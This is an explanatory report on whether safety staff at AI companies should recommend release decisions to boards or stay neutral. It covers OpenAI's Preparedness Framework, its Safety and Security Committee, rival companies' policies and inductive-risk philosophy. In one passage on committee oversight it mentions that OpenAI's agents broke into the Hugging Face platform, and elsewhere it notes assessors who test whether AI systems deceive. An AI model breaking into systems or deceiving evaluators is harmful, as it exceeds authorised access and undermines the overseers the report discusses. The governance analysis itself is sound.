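# Should safety staff recommend a decision to the board, or stay neutral?

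## What is the difference between recommending and staying neutral?

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ safety staff to find out how much harm a system could do and how well its safeguards work. These staff often know more about the risk than anyone else in the company, but they do not decide whether to release the system. The recognised authority to make that decision, called the decision right, belongs to a chief executive, the directors, or a committee of directors. In this report, "the board" means whoever holds the decision right or can reverse the decision.

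The arrangement leaves open how the staff should advise. They can recommend which option the board should choose, or they can give neutral advice, which presents findings, estimates and options without favoring any option. Civil servants, company lawyers and engineers face the same choice.

### One release, five memos

Suppose a board must decide whether to release a new model. The safety staff put the chance of a serious incident within a year of release at 4%, and the board accepts the figure. The two sides differ in their risk threshold, the probability of harm above which a person or body would not release. The staff would hold the model above 3%, the board only above 6%. So the staff would hold and the board would release, although they agree on every fact. (At 2% both would release and at 8% both would hold, and the form of the memo would hardly matter.)

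| Form of advice | What the staff write | What the board does |
|---|---|---|
| Findings only | "We put the chance of a serious incident within a year of release at 4%." | Releases |
| Options with consequences | "Full release: 4%. Release to vetted business customers only: 2%, with most of the first year's revenue lost. Hold for three months: almost no risk in that time, but a rival may release first." | Probably releases in full |
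| Conditional recommendation | "If the board will accept a 4% chance of a serious incident, it should release. If its limit is lower, it should hold." | Releases |
| Plain recommendation | "We recommend that the board hold the model." | Depends on what else it knows |
| Veto | "We do not consent to release." | Holds |

If the memo gives only findings, the board releases because the 4% risk is below the 6% limit. But directors have to supply that limit themselves, and one who has never put a number on the risk she would accept has nothing to compare the 4% with.

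Staff can change the board's decision just by listing the options, without recommending any of them. The board may still choose full release, since it falls within the board's limit and earns the most. But the limit only rules options out and doesn't rank the rest, so a board that had not thought of releasing only to vetted customers may decide that halving the risk is worth the lost revenue.

With the conditional recommendation, the board again releases the model, this time after working out its own limit. The staff reason from the estimate to the action, but the board supplies the limit, so the staff's own limit of 3% doesn't affect the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* studies a related contrast, between asking experts to predict the effect of each action and asking a single expert to name an action. In the second case, the aim is to get the expert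 to name the action the decision-maker would most prefer. The conditional memo achieves this, but a plain recommendation from staff who are more cautious than the board does not. Asking for predictions gives experts a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision-maker might take any of them, because nobody can score a forecast about an action that wasn't taken. For example, if the board holds the model back, it will never learn whether the 4% estimate was right.

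A plain recommendation is the only form whose effect depends on what the board knows about its staff. If the memo also contains the 4% figure, and the board knows that its staff draw the line at 3%, the recommendation adds no information about the risk and the board releases. If the board does not know where the staff draw the line, it may suspect that they have seen something the figure leaves out. If the memo contains no figure, the board can infer only that the risk exceeds the staff's limit. The staff would have made the same recommendation at 3.5% and at 30%, so the board may well hold. How much weight it should give their recommendation depends on how much more cautious it believes they are than the board itself.

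A veto is a right to block a decision, so safety staff who hold one are more than advisers. If they have a veto, the company withholds the model even though the board would rather release it, and the company's limit in practice becomes 3%.

Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, observed that psychologists who study advice had typically counted only recommendations of which alternative to choose. They examined three other types: recommendations of what not to choose, information about the alternatives, and recommendations on how to decide. Under their scheme, the first two memos in the table are information, and "hold the model" is advice against releasing. The conditional memo comes close to advice on how to decide, since it directs the board to its own limit.

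Staff can also give information and a recommendation together. The Psychologist quotes Dalal and Bonaccio's suggestion that advisers should at least give information along with their recommendations. In the invented case, the memo would put the 4%, the options and the words "we would hold" on the same page.

### Who recommends, who agrees, who decides

The table sorts memos by their content, but a company also has to settle who has which role. A common vocabulary for this is RAPID, which Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko, partners at the consultancy Bain, set out in the *Harvard Business Review* in January 2006. Their shorter account, Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?*, lists five roles: recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. "Perform" means carrying out the decision and matters little here, but the other four are directly relevant to safety staff.

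People with an input role supply information. Rogers and Blenko say good decisions rest on evaluating facts rather than seeking opinions, which suggests that input is neutral advice. But in a Forbes article with Michael Mankins, they say people with input may also give their own judgements about a proposal, though they may not veto it. So the scheme does not settle whether a safety researcher with an input role should tell the board what she would do.

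In Bain & Company's *RAPID® Decision Making*, each decision has only one recommender, who leads the process, gathers the input and brings the result to the decider. The recommender may either make a proposal or offer alternatives, so someone in the "recommend" role can still give neutral advice.

It matters a good deal whether safety staff are the ones who recommend. Suppose the product team makes the recommendation and safety staff only give input. Under RAPID, the recommender should take that input into account but doesn't have to act on it. The board then reads a proposal to release the model, written by people whose job is to ship it and who decide how prominently to mention the 4%. Safety staff in that position may worry less about their right to recommend than about whether the board sees their findings at all.

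"Agree" is the RAPID role closest to a veto. Bain & Company describes it as a stronger form of input that implies a veto power, and says companies should therefore use it sparingly, such as for legal counsel on certain decisions. It is weaker than the veto in the table, however, because anyone who blocks a proposal must offer an alternative or take the dispute to the person with the "D", the right to decide. If the recommender and the objector cannot agree, that person makes the final call. Safety staff with this role could stop the product team's proposal on its way to the board, but they could not stop a board that had heard their objections and still wanted to release, so in the invented case the board would release.

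The decider commits the organisation and is primarily accountable for the outcome. Bain prefers this to be one person. If a group holds the role, Bain wants it to agree in advance how to settle disagreements, for instance by majority vote or by letting the chair decide. This usefully corrects the invented case, which gives the board a single threshold of 6%. A real board has several directors, perhaps with one limit each and perhaps with none, and a rule for combining their votes.

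Bain sells RAPID and relies on stories about its clients to argue that clear roles speed up decisions, so RAPID is more useful as a vocabulary than as evidence. One of those stories shows a limit of assigning roles. When a division of Intel gave its product managers only an input role, some of the general managers kept second-guessing the person assigned to decide until the head of the division reinforced the new roles.

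### Deference and accountability

Deference means adopting an adviser's view because the adviser holds it, without judging the matter afresh. Suppose the staff report a 4% risk and recommend holding, but the board's own limit is 6%. If the board keeps that limit and holds anyway, it has deferred. If the staff's reasons convince it that 6% was too high, it has not deferred, because it has changed its mind on the merits.

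All advice, even neutral advice, involves some deference. The directors cannot rerun the tests, so they take the 4% estimate largely on trust. With neutral advice, the board defers to staff only on the estimate and chooses between the options itself. How much the board gains from this depends on how much the estimate leaves it to decide. If the estimate in the example had been 40%, a board that believed it would have had no real choice.

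In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On that definition, the same person can be accountable to one forum and act as a forum for somebody else. The board answers to shareholders, regulators or courts for the release. The staff answer to the board for the quality of the 4% and, if they make a recommendation, perhaps for that as well.

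### Neutrality, silence and soft wording

People who object to neutral advisers are often thinking of advisers who kept quiet or softened a warning. Both are failures to inform, and an adviser can make them with or without recommending a decision.

Silence means withholding a finding or concern that the board would want to know about. Staff are silent if they leave the 4% out of the memo, or if they report it but omit that the monitoring system failed its last test. Staff can make a recommendation and still be silent, for example by writing "we recommend holding" without giving their estimate. They can also stay neutral without being silent, by reporting every finding and concern but giving no view on the choice.

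An adviser who has to leave something out can still say that something is missing. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI agreed terms with outside assessors of its models, including Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive or act covertly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its published reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers can discount those conclusions accordingly even without knowing what was removed. Safety staff can likewise tell a board that they have left something out when, for example, a customer's contract forbids them to share a test result.

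Soft wording is harder to spot than a missing finding, because the finding is still there in some form. Suppose the staff know that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards are in place, is 4%, but they write that "some residual risk remains, which we consider manageable". A director could read that as 1% or as 10%. The board would release at 1% and hold at 10%, but either way it would be acting on a guess. Alarming wording can also mislead. A board with a 6% limit might hold because the staff expressed "grave concerns" about a 4% risk. Staff can test a sentence by asking whether a director could compare the risk it describes with her own limit and tell which is higher.

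Neutrality is hardest to distinguish from silence when the staff's own view is itself useful information. If everyone on the safety team would hold back the model, many boards would want to know. If a board asks "what would you do?" and the staff don't answer, it has all the findings about the model but not the opinion it asked for. The staff have still remained neutral by the definitions used here, because they withheld a choice between options and not a finding about the risk, though a director might understandably be unsatisfied with that distinction.

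### Two hard cases

In the first example, the staff's memo recommends nothing but lists only the options they like. It offers the board release to vetted customers at 2% and a three-month hold, and leaves out full release at 4%. Both listed options are below 3%, so the staff have applied their own threshold before the board could apply its own, and they have removed the option the board would probably have chosen.

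Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes on how experts advise governments, distinguishes an "issue advocate" from an "honest broker". In his example, retold in an American Scientist review of his work, a visitor asks where to eat. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while the honest broker gives information on all of them. A passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* defines the honest broker by an effort to expand or at least clarify the scope of choice, whereas the trimmed memo narrows it. Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* also describes a "stealth issue advocate", an expert who hides advocacy behind a façade of science, and the label fits staff who trim the list on purpose.

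No memo can list every option, and staff may leave one out because they honestly think no sensible board would want it. They can fix this by adding one line: "We have left out full release because we would not accept a 4% risk." This turns a hidden recommendation into an open one, of the kind Dalal and Bonaccio describe as advice on which alternative not to choose, and the board can still choose that option.

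The other hard case is a finding in the words "safeguards are sufficient". It sounds like a test result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, shows how close it comes to a recommendation. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it is confident that they do, it can make that finding and recommend deployment in the same step. OpenAI's leadership then takes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. (The wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.)

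If the residual risk is 4%, for example, staff who accept at most 3% would write "not sufficient", while staff who accept up to 6% would write "sufficient", based on the same tests. The word therefore depends on a threshold, and the reader can't tell whose it is. AI Lab Watch similarly complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

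If the board set a 6% limit beforehand, staff who call the safeguards sufficient are reporting a finding that the estimated risk is within that limit. If nobody set a limit, the staff have applied their own, and their statement works as a recommendation even if it is phrased as a finding. (Philosophers dispute whether a word like "sufficient" can ever be free of value judgements.) OpenAI's rules ask for the report behind the finding to include an assessment of residual risk and any notable limitations, but they don't require the assessment to be a probability. A director who hears only the word "sufficient" can ask for the estimate and the limit. In the invented case, a candid answer would be "4%, which is within your limit of 6% and above the 3% we would use ourselves."

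## Who decides on a release at AI companies, and what do safety staff tell them?

OpenAI's rules call for a recommendation before the company releases a powerful model. The recommendation goes to the chief executive, who may reject it, and a committee of the board can then stop the release. The published rules do not require anyone to send the recommendation to that committee, but the committee can ask for it.

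### OpenAI's procedure

The procedure comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

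A release that may involve either level goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of what the model can do and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a closer study.
2. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and gives evidence of how well those safeguards work.
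3. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. It may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence first.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports from the company's leadership. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

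In RAPID terms, the Safety Advisory Group has the "recommend" role and the chief executive has the "decide" role. Nobody below the board has the "agree" role, so nobody there can force a dispute to a higher level by withholding consent.

OpenAI describes the group as cross-functional and made up of company leaders, so its members need not all be safety staff. The chief executive's office appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms, which it can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation could reflect the chair's view over other members' objections. Directors should not mistake the group's recommendation for the view of an independent body, although executives usually choose their own advisers and being appointed by the boss doesn't make someone timid.

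The group also cannot delay a release by staying silent, because OpenAI's leadership can decide without its participation. In the framework's wording, the group has no ability to "filibuster". This rule makes sense, because otherwise an advisory group could in effect veto a release by never finishing its review. But the rule also lets the company release a model without any recommendation, and the framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the board when that happens.

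### Can the group recommend against release?

The framework lists three options for the group once it has seen the evidence on safeguards. The group can find them sufficient and recommend deployment, or it can ask for further evaluation. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend other conditions for the deployment, or more and better safeguards, but the framework does not list recommending against release as an option.

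In the invented case from the previous section, suppose the group shares the staff's limit of 3%. Full release carries a 4% risk, so the group would find the safeguards insufficient and might propose release to vetted customers only, which carries a 2% risk. If even that were too risky, it could recommend safeguards that don't exist yet, which amounts to recommending that the company hold the release. The group can therefore recommend delaying a release or changing its conditions, but its listed options don't include recommending that the company abandon a release whatever the safeguards.

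How much this matters is debatable. Elsewhere in the framework, the group has the broader task of recommending "potential next steps" and explaining its reasons, and nothing forbids it from recommending against release. OpenAI has also committed not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, so a finding of "insufficient" should block the release if the chief executive accepts it. However, OpenAI asks the group to strive to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating the risk. An adviser who follows that instruction will look for the smallest change that makes a release acceptable. Such a change is often what a company needs, but a director should know that the group was asked to look for one.

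When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have already crossed the same thresholds. If a rival has released a similar model with weak safeguards, OpenAI's release adds less to the total risk, so the group could reach a more permissive finding on the same test results. A board might want to decide for itself whether to make that allowance, but it can only do so if the group reports the model's risk separately from the comparison with rivals.

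### Does the board's committee have the final say?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns "all final decisions" to the chief executive, gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", and lets the board as a whole reverse decisions. Press reports in September 2026, however, described the committee as having the final say on releases.

OpenAI's later memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) largely settles the matter. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation that runs the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and would have "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and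 security. The committee can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

The press reports are right that the committee can stop a release, but wrong if they mean that it decides each one, because the chief executive still makes the ordinary decision. The committee can veto a release or attach conditions, but nothing in the memorandum lets it order the release of a model that the chief executive wants to hold back. In the invented case, a chief executive with a limit of 6% would release at 4%, and a committee with a limit of 3% could stop the release. If the limits were swapped, the chief executive would hold the model back and the committee would have nothing to veto.

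It is unclear whether the committee's approval right means that every major release needs its consent or that it may step in when it chooses. The answer is in a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, complains that OpenAI has neither published the contract's wording nor explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It also wants OpenAI to release the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

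The committee began with less power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four members, so the committee included one of the people it advised the board about. The 2025 memorandum bars the committee's chair from being a director of the corporation.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay of a model. He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback. Kolter has the most reason to present the committee as effective, and his testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes, leaves out which models the committee delayed and why. Still, it suggests that requests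 for information may delay more releases than formal requests for a delay do.

The memorandum also requires the committee's members and the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This changes what a useful memo would contain. In the invented case, the board learned from the options memo that limiting release to vetted customers would lose most of the first year's revenue. A chief executive would want to know that, but a committee member would have to disregard it unless the lost revenue somehow harmed the mission. She would also find it hard to use a recommendation that had already weighed risk against revenue.

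### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano has the background to examine a risk estimate himself. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and went on to evaluate advanced models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government post he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

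The distinction between director and observer matters because everyone except Kolter sat on both boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that the nonprofit should have, within a year, at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, including the committee's chair. Christiano's appointment appears to meet this condition a few weeks before the deadline.

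Christiano (2026) also made his views public in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, which put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. (The 4% figure is the same as the one in the invented memo by coincidence. It refers to AI development in general, not to the release of one model.) He called the figures subjective and did not claim they came from a precise model. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and listed slowing development as one step a company could take.

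The previous section assumed that directors take the staff's estimate largely on trust. Christiano has less need to do that, and he can ask how staff arrived at their 4% and what would change it. He could also give the committee a judgement that staff had left out of a neutral memo. But he is only one member, and he still depends on the company for the test results.

### What advice reaches the committee?

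Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, and the committee gets its reports from that same leadership. The framework doesn't require the group to write to the committee or appear before it. The published text would allow the chief executive to pass on the recommendation in full, summarize it, or report only his decision.

Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The directors' entitlement is less definite. The committee has a broader power to require whatever information it needs for oversight, but if it doesn't know that the group objected, it may not think to ask why.

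The memorandum with the California Attorney General helps a little by entitling the committee's chair, Kolter, to attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees. Kolter is also entitled to all the information the board regularly receives, along with anything else it receives on AI safety and security. But if the chief executive doesn't show the directors a recommendation, Kolter won't see it by this route either.

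Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can find things out for itself. Its members work part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It also could not establish whether the committee knew of earlier security failures before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. These gaps in the public record are weak evidence, because a company could easily employ such staff, or brief its directors, without announcing it. If the committee has no analysts of its own, it can insist on having some, because the memorandum obliges the corporation to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, free of charge. If the corporation and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

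It can also draw on people outside the company, such as the assessors OpenAI took in under the pilot that its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. But the simplest fix would be a rule that the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with any dissent, goes to the committee and the chief executive at the same time. The chief executive would still have the right to decide.

### Has OpenAI changed its rules since August 2026?

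OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to Astra, an upcoming model that had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. No revised version appears to have been published by late November. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still pointed readers to the company's page on the April 2025 framework. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a similar arrangement, in which staff may review determinations with the Safety Advisory Group and the committee oversees them.

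Because of the delay, the April 2025 text does not mention that OpenAI now has two boards, or that the committee can halt a release that the thresholds would permit. It also contains no standards for safeguards on a Critical model, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had one. The group can compare a High model's safeguards with written guidelines, but it had no published standard for Astra's, so if it advised that they were sufficient, it relied unusually heavily on its own judgement.

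The people who prepare the evidence have also changed. In late July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks, and spread the work over other teams. The Russian technology site iXBT relayed this from the Financial Times in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, and the reorganisation did not necessarily weaken its advice. But the group once received its reports on biological and cyber risks from one specialised team, and now depends on several, which may have other work to do.

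Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. In it the company promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform that record "as available and appropriate", which is looser than the older procedure. Not For Private Gain objects that the newer document omits the group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and that the newer document is the one OpenAI can be penalised for breaching in California. OpenAI would presumably answer that the two documents work together, and the newer one does refer readers to the older one's appendix for "additional detail" on how the company decides on deployments. But that reference is a weak basis for treating the whole advisory procedure as a legal commitment.

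Neither document states a probability of harm above which OpenAI would not release. The older one requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the newer one requires it to keep the risk within "acceptable levels". The directors could write down their own limit, but nothing published suggests that they have.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic has given its senior safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a more direct role in the decision. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff compiled a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the officer decided together whether the company could go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback from inside and outside the company with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.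 The board also had to approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Trust.

Anthropic's directors thus received the underlying report and the internal feedback on it, which OpenAI's rules don't guarantee. A researcher who disagreed could expect her criticism to reach them. But the directors also received a decision that the executives had already made, and the policy did not require anyone to give the board a recommendation. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which is built around published Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, so the 2025 roles may no longer hold.

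Google DeepMind gave the decision to internal councils. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a warning level triggered a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to review and approve. The framework did not describe a recommendation to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, was closer to OpenAI's approach. Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed, analyzed the risk that remained after safeguards. A leadership team then asked for more testing, required further safeguards, or approved the release. The framework did not specify whether the teams and reviewers should also recommend one of these options.

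### What laws and agreements ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers their internal governance, but it doesn't specify who should advise the board on a release. Its most direct provision for directors requires these developers to give staff an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. An engineer can therefore get a warning to the board even if it has stalled at a lower level. But a quarterly report may arrive after the release, and a channel for warnings doesn't replace a recommendation made before the decision.

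The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for a supervisory body, such as the board or one of its committees, to be responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. It also calls for someone to assure that body that the company is managing those risks properly. This assurance is closer to an audit than to a recommendation. An internal auditor can tell the board that staff followed the procedure and that the 4% estimate is sound without saying whether 4% is too high.

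For European purposes, OpenAI has given this oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. Both the directors and the Foundation's committee receive material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI does not explain what happens if the two disagree about a model.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. A company without a safety committee would gain one for its staff to advise, but would still have to decide whether staff should recommend a decision.

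The table shows the companies' written rules. Directors can normally overrule their executives even without a safety rule, so the last column covers only what the safety rules provide.

| Company and rules | Adviser | Form of advice | Decider | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, with the October 2025 memorandum) | Safety Advisory Group | Finding on safeguards plus a recommendation | Chief executive or delegate | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
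| Anthropic (May 2025, since replaced) | Staff who compile the capability report, and reviewers | Report and feedback; no required recommendation to the board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No reversal step; the board and the Trust hear before the company proceeds |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Staff who prepare the response plan | A plan for approval | Internal councils | No reversal step |
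| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, other reviewers | Analysis of remaining risk | Leadership team | No reversal step |

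## Can an adviser be neutral, and does the board have a right to it?

The main argument for neutral advice is about authority. Applied to a release decision, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How much risk to accept is a question of values, which test results can't answer.
2. The board has the authority to settle that question, and safety staff do not.
3. Staff can report the facts about a risk without bringing in their own values.
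4. So staff should report the facts and leave out what they would do.

Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, calls the government version of this view the "neutral advisor ideal" and thinks it is common among research scientists, science advisers and philosophers. The view is appealing because most people would not want a few engineers to decide how much danger everyone else should live with, however well the engineers had measured it.

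### Is acceptable risk a question of values?

Mostly it is. In the invented case, the staff and the board agree on the 4% and differ only in their limits. A simple calculation shows what those limits imply. Let G be the good that a release does if nothing goes wrong, let L be the harm of a serious incident, and count holding the model as zero. If the probability of an incident is p, releasing is better on average than holding when

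(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

On this formula, a board with a limit of 6% treats an incident as about 16 times as bad as a trouble-free release is good. Staff with a limit of 3% treat it as about 32 times as bad. No test of the model can show which ratio is right, because choosing one means weighing benefits such as revenue and useful products against injuries.

But the ratio also depends on facts. The staff may imagine an incident that shuts down several hospitals, while the directors imagine a week of bad press. In that case they disagree about what would happen, and evidence could bring their limits closer together. Staff who report the 4% without describing the likely harm leave out something the directors need to set a limit. The premise is sound if the board knows how bad an incident would be, but otherwise the two limits may differ only because the directors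 lack that information.

### Does the 4% already contain a value judgement?

The premise that staff can report facts without values has drawn the most criticism from philosophers. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

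Rudner's argument works very well against a finding that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, as OpenAI's rules put it, even if the board has already set a limit. Suppose the limit is 6% and the staff's best estimate is 4%, but there is a one-in-five chance that better tests would put the figure above 6%. Some staff would accept that chance and write "sufficient". Others would want it to be no more than one in twenty. The board has decided how much risk to accept but not how sure it wants to be about the estimate, so the staff decide that for it.

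An obvious response is that staff should never write "sufficient" and should report only the probability. Jeffrey (1956) argued for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that had passed a test on a sample. The evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe can't suit both the vet and the physician. If the scientist gives them a probability, each can weigh it against the stakes of his own decision.

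OpenAI's chief executive and its board's safety committee may have different limits, like the vet and the physician in Jeffrey's example. Both can use the figure "4%", but a single verdict of "sufficient" may not suit both. Jeffrey accepted that a scientist could judge separately, for each use, whether a hypothesis was acceptable, although he didn't think this was her job as a scientist. His example is therefore a strong argument against giving one verdict for every purpose, but a much weaker one against telling a particular board what to do about a particular model, because staff then know what their finding is for.

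Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. By his argument, staff who report a probability of 4% must first accept the hypothesis that it is 4%, so they still have to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that this was one of the strongest objections to his view.

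Safety staff may have to derive a figure like 4% from conflicting evidence. Suppose automated tests point to 2%, attempts by experts to break the safeguards point to 4%, and the record of earlier models points to 7%. The staff could report either 2% or 7% without lying. If they are most afraid of giving too little warning, they may report 7%, and the board will hold the model. If they are most afraid of raising a false alarm, they may report 2%, and the board will release it.

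The philosopher Heather Douglas made the general point against Jeffrey in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). An estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, so a scientist must judge whether it is accurate enough, and dismissing the remaining doubt as unimportant is a moral judgement. But as Roussos explains, Douglas lets values play a role only after scientists have considered all the evidence, and only where it leaves a gap. On her view, staff may lean towards the cautious end of what their tests leave open, but they must not report 7% when the evidence clearly points to 2%, even if they think the release is a terrible idea.

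Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was faulty, but revives his conclusion. Rudner assumed that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. Steele starts from a more general assumption about the form in which advisers must report their results. Suppose a company's board paper template has boxes for "low", "moderate" and "high" risk, and "moderate" starts at 5%. Staff whose estimates run from 2% to 7% have to tick one box, so they must choose which mistake they would rather make. A template with a space for a single percentage causes a smaller version of the same problem.

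### Can careful wording keep values out?

The best defence of neutrality against these arguments is that staff can change what they write. Betz (2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*) grants that scientists have to make value judgements if they give plain answers under uncertainty, but denies that they must give plain answers. They can weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, so that a policymaker can rely on it as she relies on the fact that plutonium is toxic.

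In the invented case, the staff could write, "Our three methods give 2%, 4% and 7%, and we can't tell which is best." They could also replace "sufficient" with a conditional statement, such as "If the board wants to be 95% sure that the risk is below 6%, our evidence does not meet that standard." The board then has to decide how to treat the doubt as well as the risk, and it should make that decision if its job is to settle questions of value.

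Betz takes as a model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists barely understand a process and should say so. In higher states they may give a direction of change, an order of magnitude or a range, and in the highest a full probability distribution. AI safety staff who are assessing a new kind of threat may often be near the bottom, where they would overstate their knowledge by giving a figure such as "4%".

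But a hedged claim can be too weak to help the board. "We cannot rule out a serious incident" is probably true of every powerful model a company will release, so it doesn't help directors choose between them. Staff have to stop weakening their claims somewhere, and where they stop can affect the decision. Betz takes seriously the worry that very careful advice leads to worse decisions, or that policymakers ignore it, but he notes that the critics who raised it offered no detailed evidence.

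There is better evidence that readers misunderstand hedges. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* describes an experiment in which people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on its probability terms. Their numbers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had the guidelines in front of them. This favors numerical ranges over verbal hedges, though directors may misread ranges too.

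So staff can't keep every value judgement out of a useful memo, but they can leave out many and disclose others. Dressel's *Inductive risk* discusses a version of the ideal on which scientists should avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". On that version, neutrality is a matter of degree. The three separate estimates are more neutral than "4%", which is more neutral than "sufficient". Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they made. He and Betz disagree about whether science can be free of values, but they would probably want similar memos. Both could approve of a line such as "We used the highest estimate because we would rather overstate the risk than understate it", as long as the memo also gave the other estimates.

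### Where does the board get its authority?

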